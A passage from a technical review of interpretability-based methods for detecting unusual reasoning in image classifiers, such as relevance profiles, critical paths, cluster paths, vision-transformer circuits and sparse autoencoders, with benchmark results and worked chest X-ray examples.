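Relevance did better than activations in every network, with standard errors of at most 0.5. The best and worst relevance rules also differed by more than 14 points for EfficientNet-B0. A related test involved matching each image to the correct one of eight prototypes. LRP with the ε-rule was right 56% to 71% of the time, compared with 25% to 42% for activations and 12.5% for guessing.

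However, both tests compare images from different classes, which may favour relevance. A relevance profile is calculated for one class's score, so it includes that class's weights. Suppose two units have weights of 2.0 and 0.1 for class P, and 0.1 and 2.0 for class Q. An image with activations of 1.05 and 0.95 is classified as P and has relevances of about 2.1 and 0.1. An image with activations of 0.95 and 1.05 is classified as Q and has relevances of about 0.1 and 2.1. The relevance profiles are far apart even though the activations are nearly the same. Relevance loses this advantage in out-of-pattern detection, which compares images with the *same* predicted class.

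The team also tested more directly whether the profile describes what the network used. They switched off the nearest prototype's most prominent channels one after another and measured how far the class logit fell. Relevance prototypes scored only slightly higher than activation prototypes, with 12.2 against at most 11.9 in VGG16 and 14.2 against at most 13.1 in ResNet-18. Activation prototypes were more stable when the team refitted the prototypes on different subsets of the data.

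The best-known results for PCX are on out-of-distribution images. Dreyer's team trained the three networks on CUB-200, a collection of images of 200 bird species, and then tested them on indoor and outdoor scenes, textures, and ImageNet photographs without birds. PCX had an average AUROC of 98.0, compared with 80.8 for the standard Mahalanobis method, which uses activations. Much of this gap comes from one collection of scenes, LSUN. With VGG16, the Mahalanobis method scored 16.9 on LSUN, so it usually rated a scene as more familiar than a bird. Without LSUN, the averages are 97.4 for PCX and 91.7 for the Mahalanobis method.

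For these networks, PCX's relevance profiles were slightly worse on average at detecting unfamiliar images in the other two datasets than the energy score, which simply adds up the exponentials of the logits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the energy score reached 89.5 and PCX 87.2. On ImageNet, the energy score reached 99.6 and PCX 99.1.

Estimating a covariance matrix takes many images, which is a problem for rare diagnoses. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per species, while a full covariance matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 separate entries. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become unstable with few images. A simpler version of PCX, which measures the straight-line distance to the prototype and uses no covariance, still scored 97.1 on CUB-200. On CIFAR-10, which has thousands of training images per class, it fell further behind, scoring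 80.9 against 87.2 for the version with covariance.

None of these benchmarks contains confirmed cases of unusual reasoning, so the closest evidence comes from individual examples. PCX gave a low likelihood to an ostrich behind a fence, a stuffed eagle hanging in a room, a cat asleep on a jaguar-print blanket and a very blurry ambulance. For the ostrich, its explanation showed that fence features were highly relevant and features of the head's shape were missing. The network had classified all four images correctly, so flagging them would not have corrected a wrong answer. A developer would still want to know about the ostrich case, because a fence is not evidence of an ostrich.

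### NERO on endoscopy images

Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, brought relevance profiles to medical images, namely pictures taken by a camera inside the digestive tract. Their method uses only the last layer of units before the output. For an image x, the relevance of unit j is

r_j(x) = Σ_c [a_j w_jc / Σ_k a_k w_kc] × ŷ_c

where c runs over all the classes and ŷ_c is the network's output for class c. The sum in the denominator runs over all units and includes the bias, which counts as an extra unit with an activation of 1. PCX explains the score of one class, while this formula adds up a unit's contributions to all of them.

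NERO then reduces the profiles to their main directions of variation, using principal component analysis, and averages them over the training images of each class. The score for a new image is

S(x) = (D(x) + λ |r_β(x)|) × B(x)

D(x) is the straight-line distance from the image's profile to the nearest class average. The second term is the relevance of the bias, scaled by λ so that its average over the training images equals the average distance. B(x) adds up the normalised activations of the units with the least relevance. The reasoning is that the most relevant units specialise in familiar images, so signs of something unfamiliar may appear in the others.

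Chhetri and colleagues stopped at the last layer because many modern networks contain attention layers and connections that skip layers, which can disrupt LRP so that the relevances no longer add up to the output. This makes NERO easy to apply to different designs, but it covers only the final step of the computation. If a network has merged a polyp and an air bubble into the same feature by that point, the profile cannot distinguish them.

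The researchers trained the networks only on normal or anatomical classes, so the networks never learned to recognise a disease. The Kvasir-v2 collection has 1,000 images in each of eight classes. Three healthy landmarks served as the familiar classes, with 2,400 images for training and 600 for testing. These were the pylorus (the outlet of the stomach), the Z-line (where the oesophagus meets the stomach) and the cecum (the start of the large intestine). The other five classes, which show abnormalities or treatment, were the OOD images. GastroVision has 27 classes of very uneven size, of which 11 normal or anatomical ones were familiar, with 3,804 training and 955 test images. The team trained a ResNet-18 and DeiT, a small vision transformer, on each collection and compared NERO with ten other methods.

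| Data and network | NERO | Mahalanobis | Best of the ten on each measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-v2, ResNet-18 | 90.8 / 28.8 | 84.1 / 54.1 | 91.8 / 35.4 |
| Kvasir-v2, DeiT | 92.7 / 19.0 | 94.5 / 21.9 | 94.5 / 21.9 |
| GastroVision, ResNet-18 | 76.0 / 74.3 | 65.9 / 89.7 | 79.8 / 71.6 |
| GastroVision, DeiT | 82.0 / 76.7 | 75.7 / 81.4 | 77.0 / 78.4 |

In each cell, the first number is the AUROC in percent and the second is FPR95. NERO had the best FPR95 in three of the four settings but the best AUROC in only one. Its clearest lead was on Kvasir-v2 with ResNet-18. On GastroVision, it accepted about three quarters of the OOD images, far too many for a clinical safety check.

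These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The number of low-relevance units in B(x) is adjustable, and Chhetri and colleagues say in their published reply to the reviewers that they reported the "absolute best value". They add that performance was good whenever this number was between 40% and 60% of all units, so the effect on the results may be small.

A bigger gap is that the study never tests the relevance distance D(x) by itself. The comparison only reports NERO's results with the complete formula, and the other methods use neither the bias term nor B(x), so readers can't tell how much relevance contributed. A reviewer asked for results without the bias term. The team replied that the term had consistently helped, mainly by reducing false positives, and promised to add these results, but the published paper doesn't include them. The reviewer also asked whether the method would work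 in radiology or dermatology, which the study doesn't test.

The task is also quite different from checking a diagnosis. The network was trained to recognize only three healthy landmarks, so when NERO detects a polyp, it is detecting an image that the network had no way to label correctly. A network trained to diagnose polyps could give the right answer for a bad reason, but these experiments include no such cases.

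### When relevance is just rescaled activation

If ŷ_c in NERO's formula is the logit, most of the formula cancels out. The logit of class c is the sum of all the inputs it receives, Σ_k a_k w_kc, and this is exactly the denominator. That leaves

r_j(x) = Σ_c a_j w_jc = a_j × (Σ_c w_jc)

The sum in brackets depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every image. For example, if a unit has weights of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2 into three classes, its "relevance" is always 1.2 times its activation. NERO would then be comparing activations, each multiplied by a fixed number. Its distances would still differ from ordinary activation distances, because units with large total weights would count for more, but they would contain no new information about how the network handled a particular image.

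Chhetri and colleagues describe ŷ only as the "network predictions", which could mean logits or probabilities. Their findings about the bias suggest that they did not use logits. With logits, the relevance of the bias would be the sum of all the classes' bias terms, which is the same for every image. But when they plotted the relevance of the bias, they found that it helped to distinguish familiar images from OOD ones, so it must have varied between images.

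If ŷ_c is a probability, nothing cancels, and the factor by which NERO multiplies each activation varies from image to image. An unlikely class can then strongly affect the profile if its logit is close to zero. For example, with two classes whose logits are 2.5 and −0.2, the probabilities are 0.937 and 0.063. The formula multiplies the weights into the first class by 0.937 / 2.5 = 0.37 and those into the second by 0.063 / −0.2 = −0.31, so the second class affects the profile almost as much as the first. NERO uses the basic LRP rule, which lacks the ε that would limit this effect.

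The same cancellation affects PCX when it uses the end of the network. ResNet-18 averages each channel of its last block over the image and feeds the averages directly into the logits. A channel's relevance is therefore its average activation times its weight into the predicted class, and that weight is the same for every image with that prediction. Multiplying a channel by a fixed number doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, because the channel's standard deviation scales by the same factor. So within one class, relevances and average activations from this layer would give identical distances if PCX didn't also turn the relevances into shares.

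Dreyer's OOD tests used this last layer. On CUB-200 with ResNet-18, PCX averaged 98.7 and the Mahalanobis method 90.7. Because relevance was traced through only one layer, the difference must come from features of PCX other than multi-layer tracing, such as dividing by the total or comparing each image with its predicted class.

In earlier layers, relevance contains information that activation alone does not. In the tiny network, the lung-edge unit's relevance was 0.9 times its activation. If D's total input fell below zero, D would output zero, and the factor would drop to 0.5 because only the route through C would remain. Two X-rays could therefore have the same lung-edge activation but different relevances, because the signal took different routes to the logit. The comparison on animal families included earlier layers, but it did not test images that shared a predicted class.

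### The nearest class or the predicted class

NERO measures the distance to the nearest class average, while PCX uses the predicted class. The difference matters when a prediction has a profile typical of another class. Suppose the network from the two-concept example also diagnoses pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung that doctors often drain too, and the average effusion profile has shares of 0.25 for the pleural line and 0.45 for the drain. The drain-driven X-ray, with shares of 0.20 and 0.50, is classified as pneumothorax. Its straight-line distance is 0.57 from the pneumothorax average but only 0.07 from the effusion average. The ordinary pneumothorax case is also 0.07 from its nearest average, so a method that uses the nearest class does not flag the drain-driven X-ray, while one that uses the predicted class flags it because of the 0.57 distance.

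Such conflicts should be uncommon at the last layer, because the logits depend directly on its activations. An image whose activations are close to the average for effusion will normally be classified as effusion. The choice matters more in earlier layers, where later computation can still lead to a different diagnosis.

Using all classes may work better for detecting unfamiliar images. Chong, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection*, trained networks that classify an image by its similarity to stored training examples, and used low similarity as an outlier score. They report that examples from all classes worked better than examples from the predicted class alone, but give no figures for the predicted class alone. An unfamiliar image doesn't belong to any class the network was trained on, so there is little reason to favor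 the predicted one. The predicted class is the natural comparison, however, when checking whether a network reached a pneumothorax prediction in the usual way.

Chong and colleagues also tested their networks on microscope images of tissue with and without tumours, after drawing random strokes on the images or changing their colours. The AUROC for strokes was between 0.51 and 0.69. For changed colours it ranged from 0.22 to 0.82, depending on the network design and the number of stored examples used in the score. At 0.22, the score usually rated recoloured tissue as more typical than the original. These results are not evidence against relevance profiles, because the score uses similarities between activations and LRP is used only to draw the accompanying heatmaps. They do show that a prototype-based score can depend heavily on settings that a hospital would have to choose without knowing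 which abnormalities to expect.

In *NCDD*, Pokhrel, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) used the same three healthy landmarks from Kvasir as NERO, but with activations. They argue that the distance to the nearest class average is not enough to identify an abnormal endoscopy image, because diseased tissue can look much like healthy tissue. Their score adds up the distances to all the other class averages and subtracts the distance to the nearest, with weights that depend on the overall strength of the activations. Without the weights, a healthy image at distances of 1, 5 and 5 from the three averages scores 10 − 1 = 9. An abnormal image at distances of 2, 3.5 and 3.5 scores 7 − 2 = 5, and the lower score marks it as unfamiliar. The extra distances help because training pushes the familiar classes apart, while images of a kind the network has never seen tend to fall between them.

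## Comparing the route through the layers

PCX and NERO each build a profile from one layer at a time, and one layer may not show how the network reached its output. Suppose an early layer has one unit for the edge of a collapsed lung and another for a chest drain, and a later unit adds their activations together, so it responds to any thin line near the chest wall. In one X-ray, the early activations are 1.8 for the lung edge and 0.2 for the drain. In another, they are 0.3 and 1.7. The later unit's activation is 2.0 for both, so the two X-rays can be distinguished only if the profile also includes the early layer.

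Nobody knows in advance which layer will reveal an abnormality, so always using the early layer would not solve the problem. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, added synthetic artefacts to medical images and found that the best layer for the Mahalanobis distance depended on the type of artefact. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*, compared detectors on about 7,800 three-dimensional MRI scans covering 20 types of anomaly. Methods that combined several layers consistently did better than single-layer methods, whose performance varied with the type of anomaly.

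In radiology, *FRODO* (2019) already computed Mahalanobis distances at several layers of a network trained on frontal chest X-rays, to reject side views and images of other things. This kind of score treats each layer separately. A path or circuit score measures whether the layers fit together in the usual way, and no published study appears to have tested one on medical images. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) searches a chest X-ray transformer for an attention head that responds to annotations, but it does not assess individual predictions. The evidence on path and circuit scores comes from digits, faces and everyday photographs.

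### What the route adds to the last layer

An early way of scoring the route as a whole appears in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). It computes one score per layer, treats the sequence of scores as a trajectory, and compares that trajectory with a typical one from the training data. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, asked whether the route really contains evidence that the last layer lacks. In theory it might not. If D measures how much familiar and unfamiliar images differ, then

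D(route and endpoint) = D(endpoint) + D(route, given the endpoint)

The last term is never negative, but it is zero if every layer's computation is reversible, because one could then reconstruct the whole route from the endpoint. Experiments are needed to determine whether the route helps in practice.

Their method starts from the class route, which is the average state of a class's training images at each layer. A small extra network is trained to predict an image's departure from the class route at the next layer from its departure at the current one. The score divides each prediction error by its usual size, squares the result, and adds these up over all layers. If one number is typically off by 0.1 and is off by 0.3 for a new image, it adds (0.3 / 0.1)² = 9. The researchers then remove the part of this "surprise" that an ordinary last-layer score already predicts, and add a fraction of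 the remainder to the last-layer score.

They tested this on 38 networks and four collections of everyday photographs, for a total of 152 comparisons. With a refined Mahalanobis distance as the last-layer score, the route lowered FPR95 in 131 of them, and by an average of 4.33 percentage points across all 152. The average reduction was 8.75 points for a nearest-neighbour distance, but only 2.69 for a score that already combined several layers. The route therefore adds information, but not much when the existing detector is good. As with most of the PCX results, though, they tested only whether a score picks out unfamiliar images.

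### Critical detection paths

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the route to one unit per layer. In a convolutional layer the "unit" is a channel, and its value is the channel's average activation, so a path through a five-layer network gives five numbers per image. The number of possible paths is enormous. The 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 alone allow about 2 × 10³¹. The researchers therefore search for paths that are good at separating normal images from anomalous ones, with a separate search for each class:

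1. Pick one unit at random from each layer.
2. Record the activations of these units for all training images of the class, and fit a boundary around them.
3. Run a mixed set of normal and known anomalous images through the network. Set the threshold so that 95% of the normal images pass, and count the share of anomalies that fail.
4. Replace the unit in one randomly chosen layer, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Keep the replacement if the path now catches more anomalies.

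The search stops after 5,000 replacements. It keeps only one candidate at a time, so it is closer to trial-and-error hill climbing than to genetic evolution, which is how Zhao's team describes it. The team repeats the search from new random starts until each class has 21 paths. When the network predicts a class for a new image, each of that class's 21 paths produces a score, and the majority determines which scores count.

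The boundary in step 2 comes from a method called support vector domain description, which looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of the training points:

minimise R² + (1 / nν) Σ_i ξ_i, subject to ‖x_i − a‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here x_i holds the path's activations for training image i, n is the number of training images, a is the centre of the sphere and R is its radius. ξ_i is the amount by which image i may fall outside the sphere, and ν sets the penalty for doing so. A standard mathematical substitution allows the boundary to be non-spherical in the original units.

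The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) or photographs (CIFAR-10). The method matched or beat six competitors in every test on unfamiliar images. With VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, it caught 98.2% of images from TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, while accepting 95% of normal images. It caught 90.7% of house numbers. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers used normal images from the test sets to choose paths and set thresholds. They also used TinyImageNet to choose the paths for this network. The house numbers are a fairer test because they weren't used to choose the paths. On them, the method's AUROC was 97.8, against 97.2 for the best competitor.

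The search results also depend heavily on which anomalies are used. Zhao's team tested this with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. They chose one set of paths using images from five attack methods and another using only the FGSM attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught by a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, again with 95% of normal images passing.

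| Attack | Paths chosen with all five attacks | Paths chosen with FGSM only |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PGD | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| JSMA | 94.2 | 88.8 |
| CW | 85.0 | 30.9 |
| DeepFool | 84.7 | 30.6 |

Paths chosen with FGSM generalise well to PGD and JSMA, but they missed more than two thirds of the examples from the other two attacks. The researchers' conclusion that these paths generalise well to other attacks is therefore too broad.

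To choose paths for pneumothorax, developers would need X-rays on which the network is known to have predicted pneumothorax in an abnormal way, which is a serious problem for a hospital. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 200 adversarial images per class from each attack. Developers who already suspect that the network relies on chest drains can test for that directly. Others could use stand-ins, such as X-rays of other body parts or images with artificial noise. The search would then favour units that react to unfamiliar images, so it might miss reliance on drains, because chest X-rays with drains are familiar images.

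It is also doubtful that these paths describe how the network decides. The search favours units that separate anomalies from normal images, whether or not later layers use them. Neighbouring units on a path may also have little influence on each other, so in this respect a critical detection path is a small sample of activations, one from each layer.

The units that matter most to a classifier's decision are evidently not always the ones that best reveal an anomaly. The team drew 21 random paths from units that layer-wise relevance propagation had marked as important to the decision, and fitted the same kind of boundary to them. With VGG16 on CIFAR-10, these paths detected 81.7% of TinyImageNet images and 65.0% of house-number images, compared with 98.2% and 90.7% for the searched paths.

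Methods that use relevant units can also miss anomalies. An older method, Effective Path, extracts the units and connections that contributed positively to the predicted class and measures how similar they are to the usual ones. It caught only 0.04% of "fooling images", which are meaningless patterns designed to get a confident answer. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a network is as confident about an anomaly as about a normal image, the extracted path looks normal too. A confident prediction based on a drain might go undetected for the same reason, if the drain's signal joins the usual route early.

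Most of the computing time is spent before the method is in use. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, 5,000 replacements took 9,681 seconds, or about 2.7 hours. The description suggests that this is the time for one path. If so, 21 paths for each of ten classes would take about 24 days in sequence, though the searches could run in parallel. A new image needs only its normal pass through the network and 21 quick boundary checks. The methods that extract a separate path for every image took 5.7 to 9.4 seconds per image on the same network.

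### Cluster paths

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) proposes paths that can be built without any anomalies. The method runs the training images through the network and sorts each layer's activations into a few groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns every point to the nearest one. A new image gets the label of the nearest centre at each layer, and the sequence of labels is its path. For example, an image assigned to clusters 2, 5 and 1 has the path 2→5→1.

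To test whether such paths reveal a shortcut, they trained a small network to tell cats from dogs after adding a red square to most of the cats and a blue square to most of the dogs. Its accuracy was 96.5% on similar images but 54% when the colours were random, so the network had learned the squares and almost nothing about the animals. Of 10,000 images, 4,578 followed one path, and all but two of those had a blue square. Another 4,572 followed a second path, and all but five of those had a red one. A further 847 followed a third path. These had squares of many colours and were split almost evenly between cats and dogs.

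Anyone who looked at the images on each path could therefore see the shortcut. A rarity score would not have exposed it, because 91.5% of the images are on the two shortcut paths. As in the earlier example where most reference cases had drains, the score would flag the images without the shortcut, on which the network was close to guessing.

How rare a path is also depends on which images one counts. Suppose a chest X-ray network has three clustered hidden layers and 10,000 training images, of which it labels 500 as pneumothorax and 20 as hernia.

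| Prediction and path | Share of images with that prediction | Share of all training images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, 2→5→1 | 400 of 500 (80%) | 420 of 10,000 (4.2%) |
| Pneumothorax, 2→3→1 | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 900 of 10,000 (9%) |
| Hernia, 4→0→2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 10,000 (0.18%) |

The path 2→3→1 is the usual one for pleural effusion, so it is common overall but rare for pneumothorax. With a threshold of 1%, counting within the predicted class flags the pneumothorax prediction that took this path. Kroeger and Bindschaedler count over all training images, which misses that prediction and flags the ordinary hernia. A version for checking diagnoses would therefore have to count within the predicted class, as with distances to prototypes. To rank cases instead of flagging them, one can take the negative logarithm of the path's share within the predicted class, which is 0.2 for the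 common pneumothorax path and 4.8 for the rare one.

Counting paths separately for each class leaves fewer images per path, and fine clustering already leaves few. The researchers applied the method to a vision transformer and 150,000 ImageNet images, using 20 clusters at each of three layers and 100 at the output. Of 800,000 possible paths, 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most frequent held 47% of the images, and the other 27,712 averaged fewer than three images each. More than half of these ordinary images therefore followed a rare path. A network that classified hair colour in celebrity photographs was easier to summarise, with five clusters at each of four layers. Its 10,000 images followed 131 paths, and the 40 most frequent held 93% of the images.

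Coarse clusters lose information, however. Kroeger and Bindschaedler measured how much by training a random forest to predict the hair-colour network's answer from the path alone. It was right 71% of the time with only the last layer's label and 81% with the labels from all four layers. With 15 clusters at the last layer, it was right about 90% of the time.

Clusters also have hard borders, and an image near a border can change its label after a tiny change in activation. When the researchers shifted the celebrity photographs by up to 5% of their width and height, accuracy was still 91.1%, but only 80.6% of the layer labels stayed the same. With four layers, that is about three changed labels for every four images. Patients never stand in exactly the same position for an X-ray, so a rarity score could flag many images because of posture. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this sensitivity as an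 advantage, since paths begin to change before the answers do. That is reasonable for monitoring a whole hospital's images for gradual drift, but the sensitivity is less helpful for deciding whether to trust one prediction.

Errors can also cluster on common paths. Two of the dominant paths for blond hair differed only at the first clustered layer. One contained portraits with warm, earthy backgrounds, including several brown-haired people whom the network had misclassified as blond. The images shown from the other had stark backgrounds and no errors. A score based on rarity would flag neither path, because both are common. With labelled cases, one could instead calculate the error rate on each path and flag those with high rates, however common they are.

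The results on out-of-distribution images come from a different version of the method, which replaces each layer's activations with six summary statistics: the maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and overall length of the activation vector. It then clusters these statistics with a Gaussian mixture, marks any layer whose statistics are improbable, and counts how often the resulting path occurred in training. The results look excellent, with an average AUROC of 0.97 for faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10 alike, and an FPR95 of 6% or 7%. On CIFAR-10, the best of the three competing methods reached an AUROC of 0.79.

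None of the six statistics depends on which unit had which activation. If the lung-edge unit has an activation of 2.0 and the drain unit 0.3, swapping the two values leaves the statistics unchanged. The detector therefore can't detect the swap at the layer where it occurs, though it might do so indirectly through the effects on later layers. The test images were also easy to recognise as foreign. They included pure noise, and house numbers shown to a network trained on faces. The researchers had already used one of the seven test collections, a set of random web images, to choose the number of clusters.

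The method at least requires little computation. On a laptop, recording the transformer's activations for 150,000 images took under an hour and a half, and clustering them took less than two minutes. A new image needs 60 distance calculations in the three middle layers and 100 at the output. These take about 146,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the network's own computation.

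### Why a sufficient subnetwork may be the wrong one

Cluster paths record which states an image passed through but don't test whether those states affected its classification. Circuit methods test for such effects by removing parts of the network. If the classification stays the same, researchers infer that the remaining parts produced it. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) showed that this inference can be wrong.

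A three-unit network shows why. Unit A responds to the lung edge and unit B to a drain, and both have an activation of 1.0. B and a third unit, E, each feed the pneumothorax logit with a weight of 1.0. E receives 1.0 from A and −1.5 from B. Its input is therefore −0.5 and its activation is zero, so the logit of 1.0 comes entirely from the drain. Removing B raises E's input to 1.0, which activates E and brings the logit back to 1.0. Because A and E reproduce the output exactly, a search for a small sufficient subnetwork could return a lung-edge circuit for a prediction that the network made from a drain.

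Khakzar's team built a pruning procedure to find such solutions and ran it on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. It kept 10% of the units, and about 69% of those had been inactive when the full network processed the image, which is a worst case by design. The figure was about 8% for a published method that learns a weight for each unit, when all its weights started at 1. On a poster about the same work, Khakzar and colleagues report that the paths from different pruning methods did not overlap, which means that many quite different subnetworks can satisfy the same requirement.

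Their remedy is to select units by each unit's contribution in the intact network, measured for example by activation times gradient. An inactive unit then gets a contribution of zero. In the three-unit network, B gets 1.0 and both A and E get zero, which is correct. This measure is close to the relevance that PCX uses, but their ranking covers all layers at once.

### Circuits in vision transformers

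*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduced Vi-CD, a method for finding the circuit that a vision transformer uses to recognise a class. It treats the attention heads and the small networks between them as nodes in a graph. Each edge represents what one component adds to a later component's input through the residual stream. The researchers give all the heads in a layer a single shared input to keep the graph manageable, so a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 2,041 edges.

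The method needs two versions of every image. The clean version is the original photograph. In the corrupted version, software has cut out the object, such as a zebra, and filled the hole with plausible background. Vi-CD then uses activation patching, which means replacing some of the network's internal values during one run with values from another run. The input to component v becomes

in_v = Σ_u [i_uv × r_u(clean) + (1 − i_uv) × r_u(corrupted)]

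where r_u is the contribution of component u, and i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. The search starts with every edge in the circuit and tests them one at a time. If switching an edge to its corrupted value hardly changes the logit difference between the target class and its competitors, the method removes that edge for good.

A separate test then checks whether the finished circuit is faithful, meaning that the network performs nearly as well when only the circuit's edges carry clean values. Żukowska's team measured this by classification accuracy and aimed to keep at least 80% of the original performance. On a standard ImageNet transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges gave near-perfect accuracy on their class. The best competing method needed about ten times as many edges.

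There is also evidence that the circuits affect the model's predictions. Writing a wrong word on a picture easily misleads CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers found circuits for this effect by using the picture with the word as the clean version and the picture without it as the corrupted one. Suppressing the word's signal along those circuits cut the success rate of large-text attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on the same number of random edges was much less effective.

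For class circuits, though, what Vi-CD can find depends on the corrupted image. Suppose a component receives 0.5 from a head that follows the lung edge and 1.6 from a head that follows a drain. In the corrupted X-ray, software has painted normal lung over the collapsed edge and left the drain alone, so the contributions are 0.1 and 1.6. Switching the lung-edge head to its corrupted value lowers the total from 2.1 to 1.7. Switching the drain head changes nothing, so Vi-CD removes its connection to the component. The resulting circuit includes only the lung-edge head, even though the drain head supplied about three quarters of the input. It still passes the faithfulness test because the drain's signal is present in the corrupted values.

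Żukowska and colleagues describe this effect as intended, since it keeps background artefacts out of an object's circuit. Someone looking for shortcuts would instead have to paint out the drain, as the team in effect did with the misleading words, and so would need to know which cue to remove.

### From a class circuit to a flag on one image

Vi-CD finds a circuit for a class rather than for a single prediction, because its search averages over 128 correctly classified images. To score one patient, we could find a circuit for that X-ray alone and measure its overlap with the class circuit. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of edges the circuits share by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits have 180 edges each and share 135, the similarity is 135 / 225 = 0.6.

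When Żukowska's team repeated the search 20 times per class with different samples of images, the similarities between circuits for the *same* class ranged between these same two values, 0.6 and 0.8. About a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges starting from attention heads were the least stable.

The threshold for flagging an image has to allow for this variation. Suppose two ordinary circuits share 148 of their 180 edges, for a similarity of 0.70. If reading a drain replaces ten of the 180 edges in one circuit, and the random variation affects all edges equally, the circuits share about 140 edges and the similarity falls to 0.64. That is well within the ordinary range, so no sensible threshold would flag it. If the drain replaces 30 edges, the similarity falls to about 0.52, which a threshold could flag. The score could therefore detect a large change of route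 but not a small one, and a single head that reads a text marker might account for only a few edges.

The variation would probably be larger with a single image, which the researchers did not test. They tried samples of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 images, and the circuits became steadily more consistent as the samples grew. They attribute the differences partly to chance in the search, where one early choice affects later ones, and partly to real redundancy, since several overlapping circuits can do the same job. If they are right about redundancy, an unusual circuit may only mean that the search found a different one of several adequate circuits, the same problem Khakzar's team found with pruning.

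Vi-CD would also be slow, because it has to test every edge at least once. Finding a circuit for one X-ray would take about 2,000 passes through the network instead of one, and would require a convincing corrupted copy of that X-ray. Faster approximations exist, but they needed ten times as many edges.

An option that needs less computation would be to keep the class circuit fixed and test whether it also accounts for the new prediction, much as ARC proposed for explanations in general. One would run the patient's X-ray with clean values on the circuit's edges and values from a healthy person's X-ray everywhere else. If the pneumothorax prediction disappeared, the network must have relied on something outside the circuit. This takes only a few passes and no search, but it works only if the class circuit does not itself rely on the drain. Żukowska and colleagues mention detecting outliers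 as a possible future use of their circuits but did not test it.

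## Comparing sparse features

Paths and circuits consist of channels, clusters and attention heads, so they share the problem that single units often respond to several unrelated things. In *Beyond Explainability*, Khosravi gives the example of a unit in a chest X-ray network that might activate for both pneumothorax and pleural effusion.

A single unit in a network can respond to several concepts because the network has to represent more concepts than it has units. It represents each concept as a direction, a pattern of activation across many units, and these directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap usually causes little confusion because only a few of the concepts appear in any one image.

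For example, suppose a layer has two units, A and B. The edge of a collapsed lung activates A, a drain activates B, and a skin fold activates both equally. If both activations are 1.41, the X-ray may show a skin fold with a strength of 2.0, or a lung edge and a drain, each with a strength of 1.41. A profile made of the two units' activations is identical in both cases.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

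A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature activations s(h), nearly all of them zero. Its decoder stores a direction d_i for each feature and rebuilds the original vector from the active ones:

h̄ = b + Σ_i s_i(h) × d_i

where b is a constant vector. Training minimises

L = ‖h − h̄‖² + γ Σ_i |s_i(h)|

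The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises all feature activation, with a strength set by γ. In the two-unit example, both explanations reconstruct the activations exactly, so only the penalty differs. With γ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 for the skin fold and 0.28 for the lung edge plus drain, so minimising the loss selects the skin fold. That is a good guess if skin folds are common and the combination is rare, but it is the wrong description of an X-ray that shows both a lung edge and a drain.

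Many newer versions drop the second term. They keep the k largest feature activations for each input and set the rest to zero.

Sparse features can correspond to the cues that matter for detecting out-of-pattern reasoning. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found features in a chest X-ray model that respond to drains crossing the lung.

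### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a layer, whereas a transcoder describes what a layer does to its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to imitate the small conventional networks inside a transformer. Their loss is

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i(x)|

where x is the small network's input, MLP(x) is its output, TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z_i are the feature activations. The only change from the autoencoder is the target, which is now the layer's output instead of the vector that went in.

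Transcoders make it easier than autoencoders do to follow a decision from one layer to the next. A transcoder feature's direct contribution to a later feature is its activation multiplied by a fixed connection strength, which depends only on the trained weights. For example, a drain feature with an activation of 1.5 and a connection strength of 0.8 contributes 1.2 to the later feature. Between two autoencoder features, the connection strength changes from image to image because the original layer still lies between them. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders to trace circuits in image models for this reason.

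Transcoders also did better in a test where the right answer was known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) built a model in which each small network's output is a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's directions were closer to these vectors than the autoencoder's, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. However, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) points out that a transcoder has to imitate one particular component, while an autoencoder can work directly on the residual stream.

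### Comparing an image with its class's usual features

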